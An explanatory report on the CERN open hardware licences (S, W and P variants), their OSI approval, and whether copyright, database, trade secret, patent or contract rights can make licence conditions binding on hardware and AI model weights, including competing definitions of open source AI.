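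Under CERN-OHL-W, the firm shares its changes to the timing circuit in the same way, but it can keep the measuring circuit closed because that circuit uses a documented interface. Under CERN-OHL-P, it can keep everything closed and only has to make sure the distributor has access to the notices that apply to the board. If it published its files, it could choose different licence terms, as long as it kept the notices, recorded its changes and enclosed a copy of CERN-OHL-P.

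Now suppose the firm also wants to put a proprietary block into the FPGA, next to the laboratory's code. A block is a ready-made piece of circuit code, such as a controller for external memory. Under CERN-OHL-S, whether the firm must publish the block's source depends on where the block came from. If it comes with the chip maker's design tools, it is an Available Component and the firm need not publish its source. CERN allowed this because most engineers have to use these tools anyway, and rewriting all the blocks that come with them could take too much work to be practical.

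If the firm buys the block separately, the block is not an Available Component under CERN-OHL-S, because it is code and not a physical part. The firm would have to publish the block's source, which the seller is unlikely to permit. If the seller refuses, the firm would have to find an open replacement or ask the laboratory for a separate licence. Under CERN-OHL-W, a block that anyone can buy is an Available Component, and the firm can use it without publishing its source.

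| Part of the firm's board | CERN-OHL-S | CERN-OHL-W | CERN-OHL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed timing circuit | Share | Share | May stay closed |
| Firm's own measuring circuit | Share | May stay closed, given a documented interface | May stay closed |
| Block that comes with the chip maker's tools | May stay closed | May stay closed | May stay closed |
| Block on general sale as code | Share | May stay closed | May stay closed |
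| Block the firm wrote and sells to nobody | Share | May stay closed, given a documented interface | May stay closed |

CERN-OHL-S is hard to use if the firm wants to have its own chip manufactured instead of programming an FPGA. Chip factories supply libraries of basic circuits that become part of the design, and the S variant does not exempt them. Very few of these libraries are open, so CERN recommends the W variant to people who need closed ones.

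The firm also cannot combine CERN-OHL-S code with code under the GNU General Public License (GPL) in one FPGA design, because each licence requires its own terms to cover the whole design. The drafters considered letting people relicense CERN-OHL-S designs under the GPL, but decided against it partly because people could then have easily escaped duties such as printing the address.

### Patents, breach and enforcement

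Under clause 7, each Licensor licenses only those of its patents that are needed to use the design as that Licensor distributed it. If the firm holds a patent on its new oscillator circuit, publishing the modified files under CERN-OHL-S gives everyone permission to use that patent in the board. If a competitor then adds a feature covered by another of the firm's patents, the permission does not extend to that patent. Under CERN-OHL-P, a firm that keeps its changes private does not become a Licensor, so it does not license any of its patents. No variant guarantees that a design is free of outsiders' patents.

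The firm loses its rights if it brings a patent suit over the design, even against someone who is not a licensor. CERN's published answers mention only suits against a licensor, but the clause covers suits against "any entity". The firm would also lose its rights if it asked a court to invalidate a patent licensed to it under these terms. Mitchell did not recall seeing this before in an open licence. The penalty is odd, since other users of the design would be no worse off without the patent.

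Under CERN-OHL-S and CERN-OHL-W, any other breach ends the licence at once (clause 8.4 of the S text). Mitchell points out that the clause makes no exception for trivial breaches. But clause 8.5 restores the licence as soon as the person stops all breaches, unless a licensor has already ended it permanently. To end it permanently, a licensor has to send a notice while the breach continues, specify the breach and allow 30 days to fix it.

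If the firm forgets to post its files, its licence ends when it ships the first boards. The licence resumes without any action by the laboratory if the firm notices the mistake the next week and posts the files. If the laboratory writes first, the firm has 30 days to comply in all material respects. If it complies but later repeats the breach, it loses the licence immediately and permanently.

Even then, customers who received the firm's modified design would keep their rights, because the firm loses its permission as a user but remains a Licensor to them. CERN-OHL-P has no equivalent of either clause.

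Clause 8.6 allows only a Licensor to enforce the licence. A customer who receives a board from the distributor without files or an address has no claim under the licence, even though clause 4 is meant to benefit such customers. The customer has to persuade the laboratory, or another designer whose work is in the board, to act. CERN follows the practice of open software here. It acknowledged that a fairly simple change to the text could have let recipients enforce the terms against their suppliers, but it worried that contributors would then face claims from people further down the chain and would avoid the licence. Mitchell contrasts the CERN licence with the Cryptographic Autonomy License, a software licence that does give users this right.

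### No limits on purpose

None of the three variants limits what people may do with the files or the products. In the preamble to CERN-OHL-S, CERN describes the licence as supporting the freedom to "use, study, modify, share and distribute" designs and the products based on them. The distributor could sell all 500 timing boards to an arms manufacturer, and the firm would owe the same files and notices as if the boards had gone to a university. The number of boards doesn't change these obligations either.

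Svorc and Katz defend the freedom to sell in their article on ventilators. In 2010, students in Boston built a prototype that they thought could cost less than $200 in bulk, when hospital ventilators cost up to $30,000. Svorc and Katz argue that a ban on commercial use would have hindered the companies with the tools and expertise to make such a machine during the pandemic. They recommend either reciprocal variant, so that companies could sell the ventilators but would have to share their improvements. They do not discuss harmful uses.

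A designer might try to add limits through a notice, since clause 4 lets the designer specify how a product must display its address. The Open Hardware Repository's *Potential for abuse in Notices for CERN OHL S v2* records a concern, raised during the Open Source Initiative's review, that unrealistic demands of this kind could make the whole arrangement no longer open source. The licence limits this risk by defining notices as credits, trademarks, addresses, records of changes, references to the licence and disclaimers. A ban on military use is therefore not a notice, but a demand for an absurdly large engraved address might qualify.

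### The Open Source Initiative's review, 2020 to 2021

Katz submitted the three texts to the OSI on 29 June 2020. Some organisations use an open source licence only if the OSI has approved it, and he wanted them to be able to use CERN's licences for designs that mix hardware and software. The reviewers therefore had to test a hardware licence against a definition written for software.

Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who chaired the OSI's licence committee, thought the S variant might reach software unrelated to the design. The licence defines Complete Source to include all the Source necessary to make a product. Making includes compiling, so she reasoned that the Complete Source would include the source code of the compiler, the program that translates the design into machine-readable form. Clause 4 says that the Complete Source "is Covered Source", which must carry the CERN-OHL-S licence. An engineer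 who used a proprietary compiler would therefore have to release the compiler under CERN-OHL-S, which only its owner can do. Chestek believed this broke the ninth rule of the Open Source Definition, that a licence must not restrict other software. The W variant avoids this problem because it says that the Complete Source "includes" Covered Source.

Katz replied on 12 October that the drafters had never meant to include tools, whether hammers, milling machines or compilers. He added that a compiler counts as an Available Component anyway, because it comes with the normal distribution of a design tool. He admitted that the sentence in clause 4 could have been clearer. It was meant to make sure that anyone who hands over the files for a product also licenses them.

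Ten days later, Chestek raised a larger question by asking Katz to assume that a particular compiler was not an Available Component. Using it would not infringe the copyright in the design, because a compiler is neither a copy nor an adaptation of it. Only a contract could therefore create a duty to license the compiler, and she wondered whether an open source licence should use a contract to impose that duty. Katz replied on 29 October that CERN did not intend to control the compiler's licence through either copyright or contract. He added that a tool is generally available even if people have to pay or sign a secrecy agreement to get it.

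This answer covers nearly every tool a designer is likely to use. It does not fully cover a compiler that a company has written for itself and shares with nobody, because it is not available to other licensees. For that case, Katz had only his earlier arguments that the drafters did not intend to include tools and that the word "compiling" implies that the compiler is separate. A court might accept these arguments, but the licence does not state the exemption explicitly.

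In November another participant, Josh Berkus, complained that the various kinds of Source formed an "intricate maze" for software people. In *For Approval*, a reply in the same discussion, Serrano (2020) explained that hardware had needed new concepts and that the drafters mainly had FPGA code in mind. Such code runs like any other program in a simulator, but becomes a circuit when an engineer uses it to configure a chip. Serrano recommended the licence for this kind of code, but did not recommend the two reciprocal variants for software in general because they are incompatible with the GPL.

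The committee recommended approval to the OSI's board in January 2021. Chestek (2021) reported in *For Approval* that the drafters' explanation had convinced her that her reading was wrong. Two members of the review list had said that the texts met the Open Source Definition, and nobody had raised objections when she asked for them. The board approved all three licences on 15 January 2021, in a category for special-purpose licences (Open Source Initiative, 2021).

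## What legal rights can make a condition binding on hardware or on weights?

The OSI approved CERN's three licences as open source, but that doesn't mean a court would enforce them. Enforcement depends on which rights the licensor holds and what the user has agreed to. If an act needs no permission, the licensor can attach a condition to it only by contract.

Software licences work well because almost everything a user does with a program involves copying it. In Jacobsen v Katzer (2008), a US appeals court held that the author of a program could enforce the terms of an open source licence through copyright. Henderson and Lemley explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that this has a limit, because American courts distinguish conditions from covenants. A condition limits the copyright permission itself, so a user who breaks it infringes the copyright.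 A covenant is a separate promise, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract if the user breaks it.

In MDY v Blizzard (2010), another appeals court required the broken term to be connected to one of the owner's rights under copyright. A duty to pass on the source code with each copy meets that requirement, but a ban on spreading disinformation may not, because copyright lets an author control copying but not a user's purposes.

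### Katz's two objections to reciprocal hardware licences

Katz points out that people need a licence to run a spreadsheet, but not to use an abacus or sell a second-hand one. Yet the heaviest duty in a reciprocal hardware licence applies to making and selling a product, acts that copyright rarely covers.

Katz saw two legal problems with this, one of which he called the "time travel problem". Someone who distributes a program under the GPL can hand over the source code at the same moment, so a court can tell at once whether they have met the condition. A hardware company copies the drawings first, which needs permission, and sells the product months later, which usually doesn't. Katz imagined a licence that lets people copy drawings only if they wear a bowler hat. This condition would be odd but workable if they had to wear the hat while copying. If they had to wear it a week later, nobody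 could say during that week whether the copying had been lawful.

Katz considered three ways to read such a clause. A breach might end the licence, so that the company could no longer copy or change the drawings but could probably keep making the product. It might make the earlier copying retroactively unlawful, which leads back to the bowler hat example. Or the clause might be a contractual promise, which binds only the company that made it. He accepted that the first reading might be enough in practice. That seems right for a company that wants to keep developing the design, because it has to keep editing the files, but a company that only wants to produce one finished version loses very little.

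He also found a drafting fault in TAPR's licence and in version 1.1 of CERN's. Both licences allowed users to distribute products provided that they supplied the files. A company that never needed permission to distribute products can ignore both the permission and its condition. Katz recommended stating the duty as a contractual obligation instead.

His other objection was that a contract does not automatically bind later owners of a product. Each seller would have to get the buyer to accept the terms and promise to impose them on the next buyer. If one seller forgets, the designer can sue that seller, but the buyer owes nothing and can resell the product freely. The claim may not be worth much either, since it is hard to calculate damages for a design that the designer gave away.

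Courts might also treat a duty to impose terms on later buyers as an unlawful restraint of trade. Katz cites Dunlop v Selfridge (1915), a British case in which Dunlop tried to enforce a minimum price for its tyres against a shop that had bought them from a wholesaler. Dunlop lost because it had no contract with the shop.

### CERN's answer

Version 2 of the CERN licence, which Katz helped draft, relies on manufacturers' need to copy the design files. Most designs are now digital, and CERN observes that "doing just about anything with them is going to involve copying". A manufacturer copies the files when it opens them, edits them or sends them to a factory, so it needs the licence. Once it exercises any right under the licence, all the terms apply, including the duties that arise when it makes and sells products.

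CERN regards the licence as a contract, with the obligations on both sides as consideration, partly because bare licences do not exist in civil law countries such as France. The text does not depend on any one right, so a licensor may rely on copyright, patents, design rights (which protect the appearance or shape of products in some countries) or database rights, whichever apply.

The final wording also deals with part of the time travel problem. In 2012 Katz was considering a rule that would let people copy the files only if they had already published the complete design. The licensor would promise not to enforce this rule until a product reached the public. Clause 3.2 of CERN-OHL-S is simpler because people promise to post their modified files when they modify them, which needs permission. Breaking that promise ends the licence, as in Katz's first reading.

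CERN's answer applies only to people who handle the files, not to a competitor who measures a finished board or a shop that only resells boards. CERN tells designers that no licence can guarantee what a court will decide.

The number of manufacturers who escape in this way depends on the product. Under section 51 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, making an object from a design document does not infringe the copyright in the document, unless the object is an artistic work. Katz thought circuit boards might be an exception, because the layout is a flat drawing and the factory reproduces it flat. A mechanical part such as a wheel has no such protection and is often easy to redraw.

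Greenbaum argues in a New York University law journal that an open hardware licence designed for 3D printing could be enforceable, because the maker has to copy a digital file to print anything. Greenbaum says existing licences fail to ensure that people credit inventors and share documentation.

### Hardware that is "born open"

Weinberg concludes more generally that, because of the gaps in copyright, hardware has no rule of thumb for when someone needs a licence. A lawyer can tell anyone who wants to reuse a program that they need a copyright licence, without looking at the program, because copyright covers all of it. But one machine may contain firmware and drawings that copyright protects, a mechanism that a patent protects and a frame that nothing protects. The frame is "born open", so people could copy it even before the designer chose a licence.

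A licence on such a part can mislead users as well as designers, since a careful user may follow terms that they have no legal duty to follow. Weinberg considers this a matter for public education and not a fault in CERN's text. Still, a reciprocal licence on a mostly mechanical design may not be legally binding on anyone, which would make compliance voluntary.

A patent could make a licence condition binding on hardware. *The Tricky Business of "Copylefting" Hardware* describes how TAPR's licence was meant to use patents in this way. Designers license their patents to everyone who complies, so a company that sells products without publishing its files risks a patent suit. But a designer can sue only if they have a patent, and in most countries it is too late to apply for one once the design is public.

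No court appears to have enforced, or refused to enforce, an open hardware licence. Lawsuits over open source software licences are also "vanishingly rare", according to Weinberg (2026). He thinks hardware licences work mainly as social signals. Community members tend to respect them and shun anyone who violates their spirit, whatever a court would say. This fits the history of White Rabbit, whose users returned improvements that its terms did not require them to share. Social pressure is less likely to restrain companies that do not care what the community thinks.

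Weinberg was writing about a dispute that may put software authors in the same position. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library, used an AI coding assistant to rewrite it and released the result under the permissive MIT licence in place of the original reciprocal one. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that the new version does the same job without copying any of the old code, and that copyright protects code but not what the code does. If the maintainer is right, AI has made it easy to reproduce what a program does without being bound by its licence, as a competitor can already do with a robot arm.

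### Copyright in weights

A developer probably has no copyright in its model's weights. If it did, it could attach conditions to downloading the weights, training them further, passing them on and running them, because all of these involve copying. Running them counts because a computer has to load the weights into memory first. No hardware designer can attach conditions to all the equivalent acts.

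The first of Henderson and Lemley's two reasons is that US copyright requires a human author. According to the US Copyright Office, a person must have exercised creative control over the work and actually formed its creative elements. The Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user says what the picture should show and the machine determines how it is depicted. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar. Engineers choose the data and the methods, but an automated process sets the individual weights, of which there may be billions. The engineers may have even less direct control over those weights than a user has over a picture.

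The other reason is that US copyright excludes procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation. Weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output, so even weights set by hand might not qualify for copyright.

Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it and it exists only to make a machine work. A US appeals court confirmed this in Apple v Franklin in 1983. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because nobody wrote an earlier version of them. Object code is a compiler's translation of text that a programmer wrote, and the programmer's choices survive the translation.

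*An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French consultancy inno3, takes the comparison with object code further. It treats weights as the equivalent of object code, and the training scripts and data as source code. inno3 has drafted a note that the owner of a program can attach to a reciprocal licence. The note states that a model built into the program is part of the program, so anyone who distributes the program has to supply the weights, the training code and either the data or a description of it. inno3 admits that a court might disagree. The note also relies on copyright in the surrounding program, so it would do little for a developer that publishes only the weights, since weights can function like object code and still have no author.

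Two other copyright claims are weaker. A developer would struggle to claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because it usually owns little of the data and US law protects a compilation only for creative selection or arrangement. Henderson and Lemley doubt that gathering whatever is available on the internet is creative enough. The developer can probably claim copyright in the code that loads and runs the model, but users can run the same weights with other software.

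Lawyers writing since then have mostly agreed. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that by mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights. McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) argues that weights do not fit patent law well either, and that the lack of copyright is a deliberate "refusal" to protect systems and methods, however valuable, rather than a gap that courts should fill. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan, who runs legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, said of a weights file that "it's basically data at that point".

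Britain may be an exception for now. Since 1988 its copyright law has protected computer-generated works that have no human author, and a developer could argue that weights are such a work. But a government report of 18 March 2026 proposed removing this protection, according to Skadden's *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (2026).

Doubts about whether copyright covers weights matter much less for permissive licences than for restrictive ones. If a developer releases weights under Apache 2.0 and turns out to hold no rights in them, users may still do almost everything the licence would have allowed. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation published OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence that grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so that users need not work out which of them exist. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no compelling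 reason to prefer it to Apache 2.0. A developer that wants to forbid certain uses, or to make users share their changes, has more reason to work out which rights it holds.

### The European database right

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a database right that lets its owner stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of a database. The right applies if the maker has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, even if the work involved no creativity. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term.

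Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) argues that weights could qualify as a database under EU law, which defines one as a collection of independent, individually accessible items arranged systematically or methodically. A single weight means nothing to a human reader, which counts against calling weights a database. But the EU's Court of Justice has read the definition broadly, and in 2015 it accepted that a topographical map could be a database. The court considered the value of the material extracted from the map to anyone interested in it, and many people are interested in weights.

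The investment is harder to establish. In a case about British horse racing fixtures, the court held that only money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. Training seems to create the weights. But the Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that weights represent information already in the training data, so training structures that information. It also suggests that the weights, being only numbers, existed before training. The first argument is plausible, but the second would make almost any calculation count as collecting data. Dreyfus (2026), a French law firm, concludes that a trained model is not a database in this sense.

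If the blog is correct, the right would cover passing on a further-trained model that still contained a substantial part of the original weights. Licensors could then enforce open licences without relying on a contract. But only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold the right. Mistral could try to rely on it for Large 4, while Moonshot, as a Chinese company, could not for Kimi K3.

### Trade secrets and patents

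Trade secret law is the usual protection for weights that a developer keeps to itself. Under US law, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. Chambers lists encryption, limits on staff access and confidentiality agreements among such measures. The protection does not require a human author and can last indefinitely.

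Trade secret law can support conditions on weights only while the developer limits who receives them and binds each recipient to confidentiality. An open-weight release ends this protection because anyone can download the file, and publishing a circuit design in a public repository has the same effect. Even while the weights remain secret, trade secret law does not stop a competitor from developing a similar model independently.

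Patents remain enforceable after a model's weights are published, as they do after a hardware design is published. A patent on the weights themselves is unlikely, because US law does not treat bare numbers as an invention. But a developer might patent a method of training a model or of running it more efficiently. Such a patent could bind someone who got the weights from a third party and never saw the licence, if running the model used the patented method.

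Using patents to make conditions binding on weights is difficult. In Recentive v Fox, a US appeals court held that an inventor can't patent the application of generic machine learning to a new field without improving the technology itself. According to Chambers, the US patent office has become more open to machine learning patents since its 2025 decision in Ex parte Desjardins. But a patent covers a technique, not a particular set of weights, so anyone who could run the same weights using another technique would avoid infringing it.

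### Clicking to accept

Most open-weight developers are left with contract law. US courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but they do not enforce terms that a site merely posts. The outcome is uncertain in cases between the two, such as a notice beside a sign-in button. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta and Stability AI, an image-model company, ask people to click to accept terms before downloading weights from their official pages.

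Clicking to accept a licence is better evidence of agreement than CERN's method, which treats a person as accepting the terms when they exercise the rights the licence grants. If a developer has no rights in its weights, a user can argue that the licence granted no rights to exercise, so using the weights did not amount to accepting its terms.

But an agreement binds only the person who clicked to accept it, as Katz had said of hardware. People often upload models again with the terms changed or missing, and those who download these copies have not agreed to the original terms. Open-weight licences make this more likely because they allow people to pass the model on. With reciprocal software, the copyright holder can threaten to sue such people for infringement, because they are copying protected code. Henderson and Lemley conclude that this threat probably does not work for weights. They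 also question what remedies a developer could get even from a user who did click.

American developers face a further difficulty called preemption, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Because copyright law is federal and contract law is state law, a court may reject a contract claim that would recreate a right like copyright. This can happen even when copyright does not protect the material, because Congress deliberately left such material free for anyone to use.

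Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In ProCD v Zeidenberg (1996), the court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who agree to it. Many courts follow that decision. But in 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying song transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court saw its claim as an attempt to control copying. In 2024 a Californian judge went further and stopped the social network X from using its terms against a company that collected public posts, writing that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system".

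Henderson and Lemley apply these cases to three kinds of term. A ban on using a model to build a competing one is the most likely to fail, because it restricts both copying and competition. A ban on commercial use has a better chance in courts that follow ProCD. Narrow rules on responsible use, such as a ban on impersonating real people, have the best chance, because they protect privacy or safety and have little to do with copying. Even these might fail if other judges adopt the reasoning in the X case.

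Mistral's hosting clause is closest to the second kind, since it in effect requires one type of business to pay. A duty to share modified weights on the same terms would probably be more vulnerable, at least in the United States, because it regulates copying and modification directly.

Developers also have a reason not to bring such a case. They train on text from websites whose owners often forbid it. If a court enforced a developer's terms, the website owners could use the ruling against that developer. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over its rules on responsible use, although some had threatened users.

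Laws against hacking do not make a condition on model weights binding. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to information on a computer do not break the federal hacking law merely by using that information in a way the rules forbid. Henderson and Lemley think retraining downloaded weights to remove their safeguards would be hard to call hacking, because the developer has already given the user the whole model. The Copyright Office has also taken the view that getting around a model's safeguards does not break the federal ban on circumventing copy protection.

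### A Chinese ruling on unfair competition

Unfair competition law can also protect weights against a stranger, as a case in Beijing shows. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had a model that turned pictures of people into comic-style images. It sued Yiruike, the company behind the photo app B612, for using the model without permission. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin under unfair competition law, but not copyright law, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports.

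The court held that a model's structure and parameters are "competitive interests" that the law protects, according to China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the case as the first in China to protect them in this way. Douyin did not need a contract with Yiruike, but it had not invited the public to download its model. A developer that had would find it harder to call the use unfair. Such a developer might still succeed against a competitor that ignored the licence, though the ruling does not settle that. In the United States, Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to defeat most unfair competition claims about copying.

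### Whether weights contain copies of other people's works

Courts in Britain and Germany have considered the separate question of whether weights contain copies of the works used to train them. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court held in November 2025 that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, in GEMA v OpenAI, a case brought by the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that their weights contained copies. The same court examined weights again in a first-instance ruling in July 2026 on the music generator Suno.

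These cases concern other people's rights against the developer. If the Munich court is right, the songwriters own the copyright in the memorised lyrics, and OpenAI gains no right in them that it could license. People who download an open-weight model might then need the songwriters' permission as well as the developer's.

In theory, a developer could use the Munich reasoning to its advantage by training a model to memorise text the developer had written, then claiming copyright in that part of the weights. Henderson and Lemley mention this possibility but think no developer would argue it, because it would support the people suing developers over their training data. Programmers who release code under a reciprocal licence could make a related claim, that a model trained on their code is a derivative work and has to carry the same licence. According to inno3, no court has yet ruled on that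 claim.

### Rights and acts compared

The table assumes that the designer or developer has already published the files. "Free" means that the right gives its owner no control over the act.

| Right | Applied to | Copy | Modify | Make or run | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Designs | Needs permission | Needs permission | Making the product is mostly free | Files need permission; products are mostly free |
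| Copyright | Weights | Probably free | Probably free | Probably free | Probably free |
| EU database right | Designs | Free, unless the files form a protected database | Same | Making the product is free | Same as copying |
| EU database right | Weights | Disputed; EU developers only | Disputed; EU developers only | Disputed; EU developers only | Disputed; EU developers only |
| Trade secrecy | Either | Free | Free | Free | Free |
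| Patent | Designs | Free | Free | Needs permission if a patent covers the product | Selling an unlicensed product needs permission if a patent covers it |
| Patent | Weights | Free | Needs permission if a patent covers the training method | Needs permission if a patent covers the way of running it | Mostly free |
| Contract | Designs | Binds those who accepted | Binds those who accepted | Binds those who accepted | Binds those who accepted, but not later buyers |
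| Contract | Weights | Binds those who accepted, subject to preemption in the US | Same | Same | Same, but does not bind later recipients who accepted nothing |

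## What would the CERN licence's terms mean for an AI model?

CERN wrote version 2 of its licence for hardware but made it usable for software too, so a developer could attach it to a model. The developer would then have to work out which files are the design and which are the product made from it. Weights can be seen as the product of training code and data, or as the design, because most people who want to change a model start from its weights. CERN's definitions allow both readings, but treating weights as the product would require people to publish far more.

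Take CERN-OHL-S, the strongly reciprocal variant, and assume that the licensor holds some right that makes its terms binding, which is doubtful for weights.

### Weights as the Product

Training produces weights by processing code and data. Under CERN-OHL-S, anything that results from processing the licensed files is a Product, so weights qualify about as well as an FPGA bitstream does. The training code and data are then the Source.

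Suppose a university publishes code and a collection of texts for training a translation model, all under CERN-OHL-S. A company adapts the code, adds two million documents of its own, trains a model and puts the weights online. The company has distributed a Product, so it must provide the Complete Source to everyone who downloads the weights. The Complete Source includes the adapted code, the training settings and the two million documents, all under CERN-OHL-S.

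The company could leave out some of the documents only if they were Available Components. Documents bought from a publisher who sells to anyone would not qualify under CERN-OHL-S, because a text collection is neither a physical part nor part of a design tool. Under CERN-OHL-W, the company might be able to name the seller instead of supplying the documents. This is uncertain, because the definition covers parts, sub-assemblies, libraries and code, and training data is not obviously a part of the finished weights. A hospital's private records would not qualify under either variant, since other licensees cannot get them. A company that added such records could not publish the weights without breaking the licence.

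These duties can stop a company from closing what others have released under CERN-OHL-S, but they would not reach a developer that builds a model from scratch. CERN notes in a footnote to its user guide that the licence places no obligations on licensors unless they are also licensees. A developer that owns its training code and data can therefore publish the weights alone. If it never released the code or data under the licence, the weights do not arise from Covered Source and are not a Product.

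A model is also harder to reproduce than a circuit board. A competent factory that follows the files for a board gets one that works like the original. Training is hard to repeat reliably even for a model's own creators, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. With the Complete Source, a skilled team with enough computers could make a similar model but probably not the same one.

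### Weights as Source

Weights can also be Source, because the CERN licence's definition of making something includes loading. An engineer who loads weights onto processors makes a running model. On this reading, the weights are the design and the running model is the Product.

This matches how people usually modify models. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European group that promotes open source in organisations, reports the argument that nobody needs the training code to build on a model, because people have made thousands of new versions of Meta's Llama without it.

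A company that changed weights released under CERN-OHL-S and distributed the result would have to publish the new weights and a dated note of the change. It would also have to supply what people need to install and use them, such as the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into fragments. Standard software for running models would probably count as a tool that the company need not supply. The company would not have to supply the original training data, which it never had. Recipients could therefore change the model freely but could not find out what data it was trained on.

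The licence does not settle which reading is correct, so who has duties depends largely on what the first publisher releases under it. If a university releases code and data, everyone who trains a model with them has duties, but if a developer releases only weights, those duties apply to everyone who changes the weights.

### The dispute over "open source AI"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had to answer the same question. Its Open Source Definition requires a program's source code in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it, but nobody could tell the OSI what that form was for an AI system. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, issued in 2024, combines the two readings. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent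 system.

The definition does not always require developers to release the data itself. In its published answers, the OSI says developers must share any data they can legally share. If others can inspect or obtain the data, perhaps for a fee, developers must say where to get it. For data they cannot share, such as medical records, a description is enough. The OSI compares obtainable data to a purchasable component in open hardware, much like CERN's Available Component. But its exemption for private data goes further than CERN's. The company that trained on hospital records could satisfy the OSI by describing them in enough detail for another hospital to build a matching set from its own patients.

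The OSI wanted open source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, and thought that requiring all the training data would confine it to a tiny niche. That practical argument is reasonable. The OSI also argues, in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*, that training data is not source code because people do not program AI systems in the usual sense. This is less convincing, since the data shapes what a model does whether or not training counts as programming.

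The OSI also says that it requires training code, but has never required compilers, because compilers are standardised and training code is not. A programmer can therefore use a different compiler. The drafters of the CERN licence made a similar assumption when they treated compilers as generally available tools.

The Free Software Foundation, which maintains the GNU licences, disagrees with the OSI about data. According to inno3's *Open Source and AI*, the foundation considers a machine learning application free only if both the training code and the data are free. It would call a system trained on private medical data nonfree, but accepts that using one could be "ethically excusable". On medical data, the two organisations therefore disagree more about what to call such systems than about whether they should exist. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports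 free software, does not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires public training data, and expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

Other critics found the definition too strict, because none of the leading commercial releases met it. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both.

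### Classes and labels instead of a single test

The Model Openness Framework, published in April 2024, lists 17 components of a model release and sorts releases into three classes. It comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts large open source projects. According to inno3, a release needs only the weights and architecture to reach Class III, the lowest. Class II adds the code for training and running the model, and Class I adds the raw datasets. Class III roughly corresponds to treating the weights as Source, while Class I is close to what CERN-OHL-S would require if the weights were the Product.

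inno3 objects that Class III lets large companies call a model open while they keep the data and training code secret. The framework has supporters outside the industry, however. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, recommend it as the reference standard for judging how open an AI system is before recognising it as a digital public good. No AI system had received that recognition when they wrote.

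The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence grew out of this framework. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) explains that academic researchers who wanted to use the framework struggled to choose a licence for each part of a release and asked for one that would cover everything. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) points out that OpenMDW applies to whatever the developer chooses to distribute and does not require any particular component. A developer could therefore release weights under it without describing the data. By August 2026, Nvidia had licensed 19 models under version 1.1.

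Government ministers entered the dispute in 2026. On 29 May, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 countries agreed on four labels, which are not binding. In order of openness, the G7 (2026) labels are:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** the weights, the code for running and training the model, and all the training data, under an open source licence.
- **Open Source AI:** the same, except that the developer may describe data that it cannot legally or technically share.
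- **Open Weights AI:** the weights and the code for running the model, under an open source licence.
- **Weights Available AI:** the same files, under a licence that restricts use.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) helped to draft the text over three months. The OSI (2026) says that the second label broadly follows the OSI's own definition but allows fewer exceptions for withheld data. "Open weights" is narrower here than in everyday use. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight release in the ordinary sense, but its hosting clause would make it Weights Available. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026. TechTarget reports that 40 were not closed, of which 20 were Open Weights and 20 were Weights Available. None qualified for either of the top two labels.

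### Can a licence show that a model is open?

In his 2024 comment to the US government, Weinberg asked whether officials could use a licence as an easy test of openness. Funders in other fields already do this when they require software to have an OSI-approved licence or a journal article to have a Creative Commons licence. Weinberg argues that this works only if the licensed thing is fairly discrete, as an article or a code repository is, and the licences are mature and widely adopted.

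Hardware does not meet these conditions well. One project may include the object, design files, instructions and software. Designers package these differently and keep them in different places, and copyright may treat each one differently. Hardware licences are also fairly recent, and it can be unclear what they control in a given piece of hardware. Weinberg thinks much the same is true of models. People disagree about whether an open model needs free weights, code, training data or some combination, and about which of these need a licence. He concludes that a developer should not be able to meet any definition of an open model just by choosing a licence, at least until people agree on definitions and the licences mature.

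The European Union did roughly what he advised against. Open Future's *Mike Weinberg on open licensing* (2024) points out that the EU's AI Act describes open source AI as software and data, including models, released under a free and open source licence. The Act is somewhat stricter for general-purpose models. According to inno3, a developer that wants the open source exemption must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but need not publish the training data.

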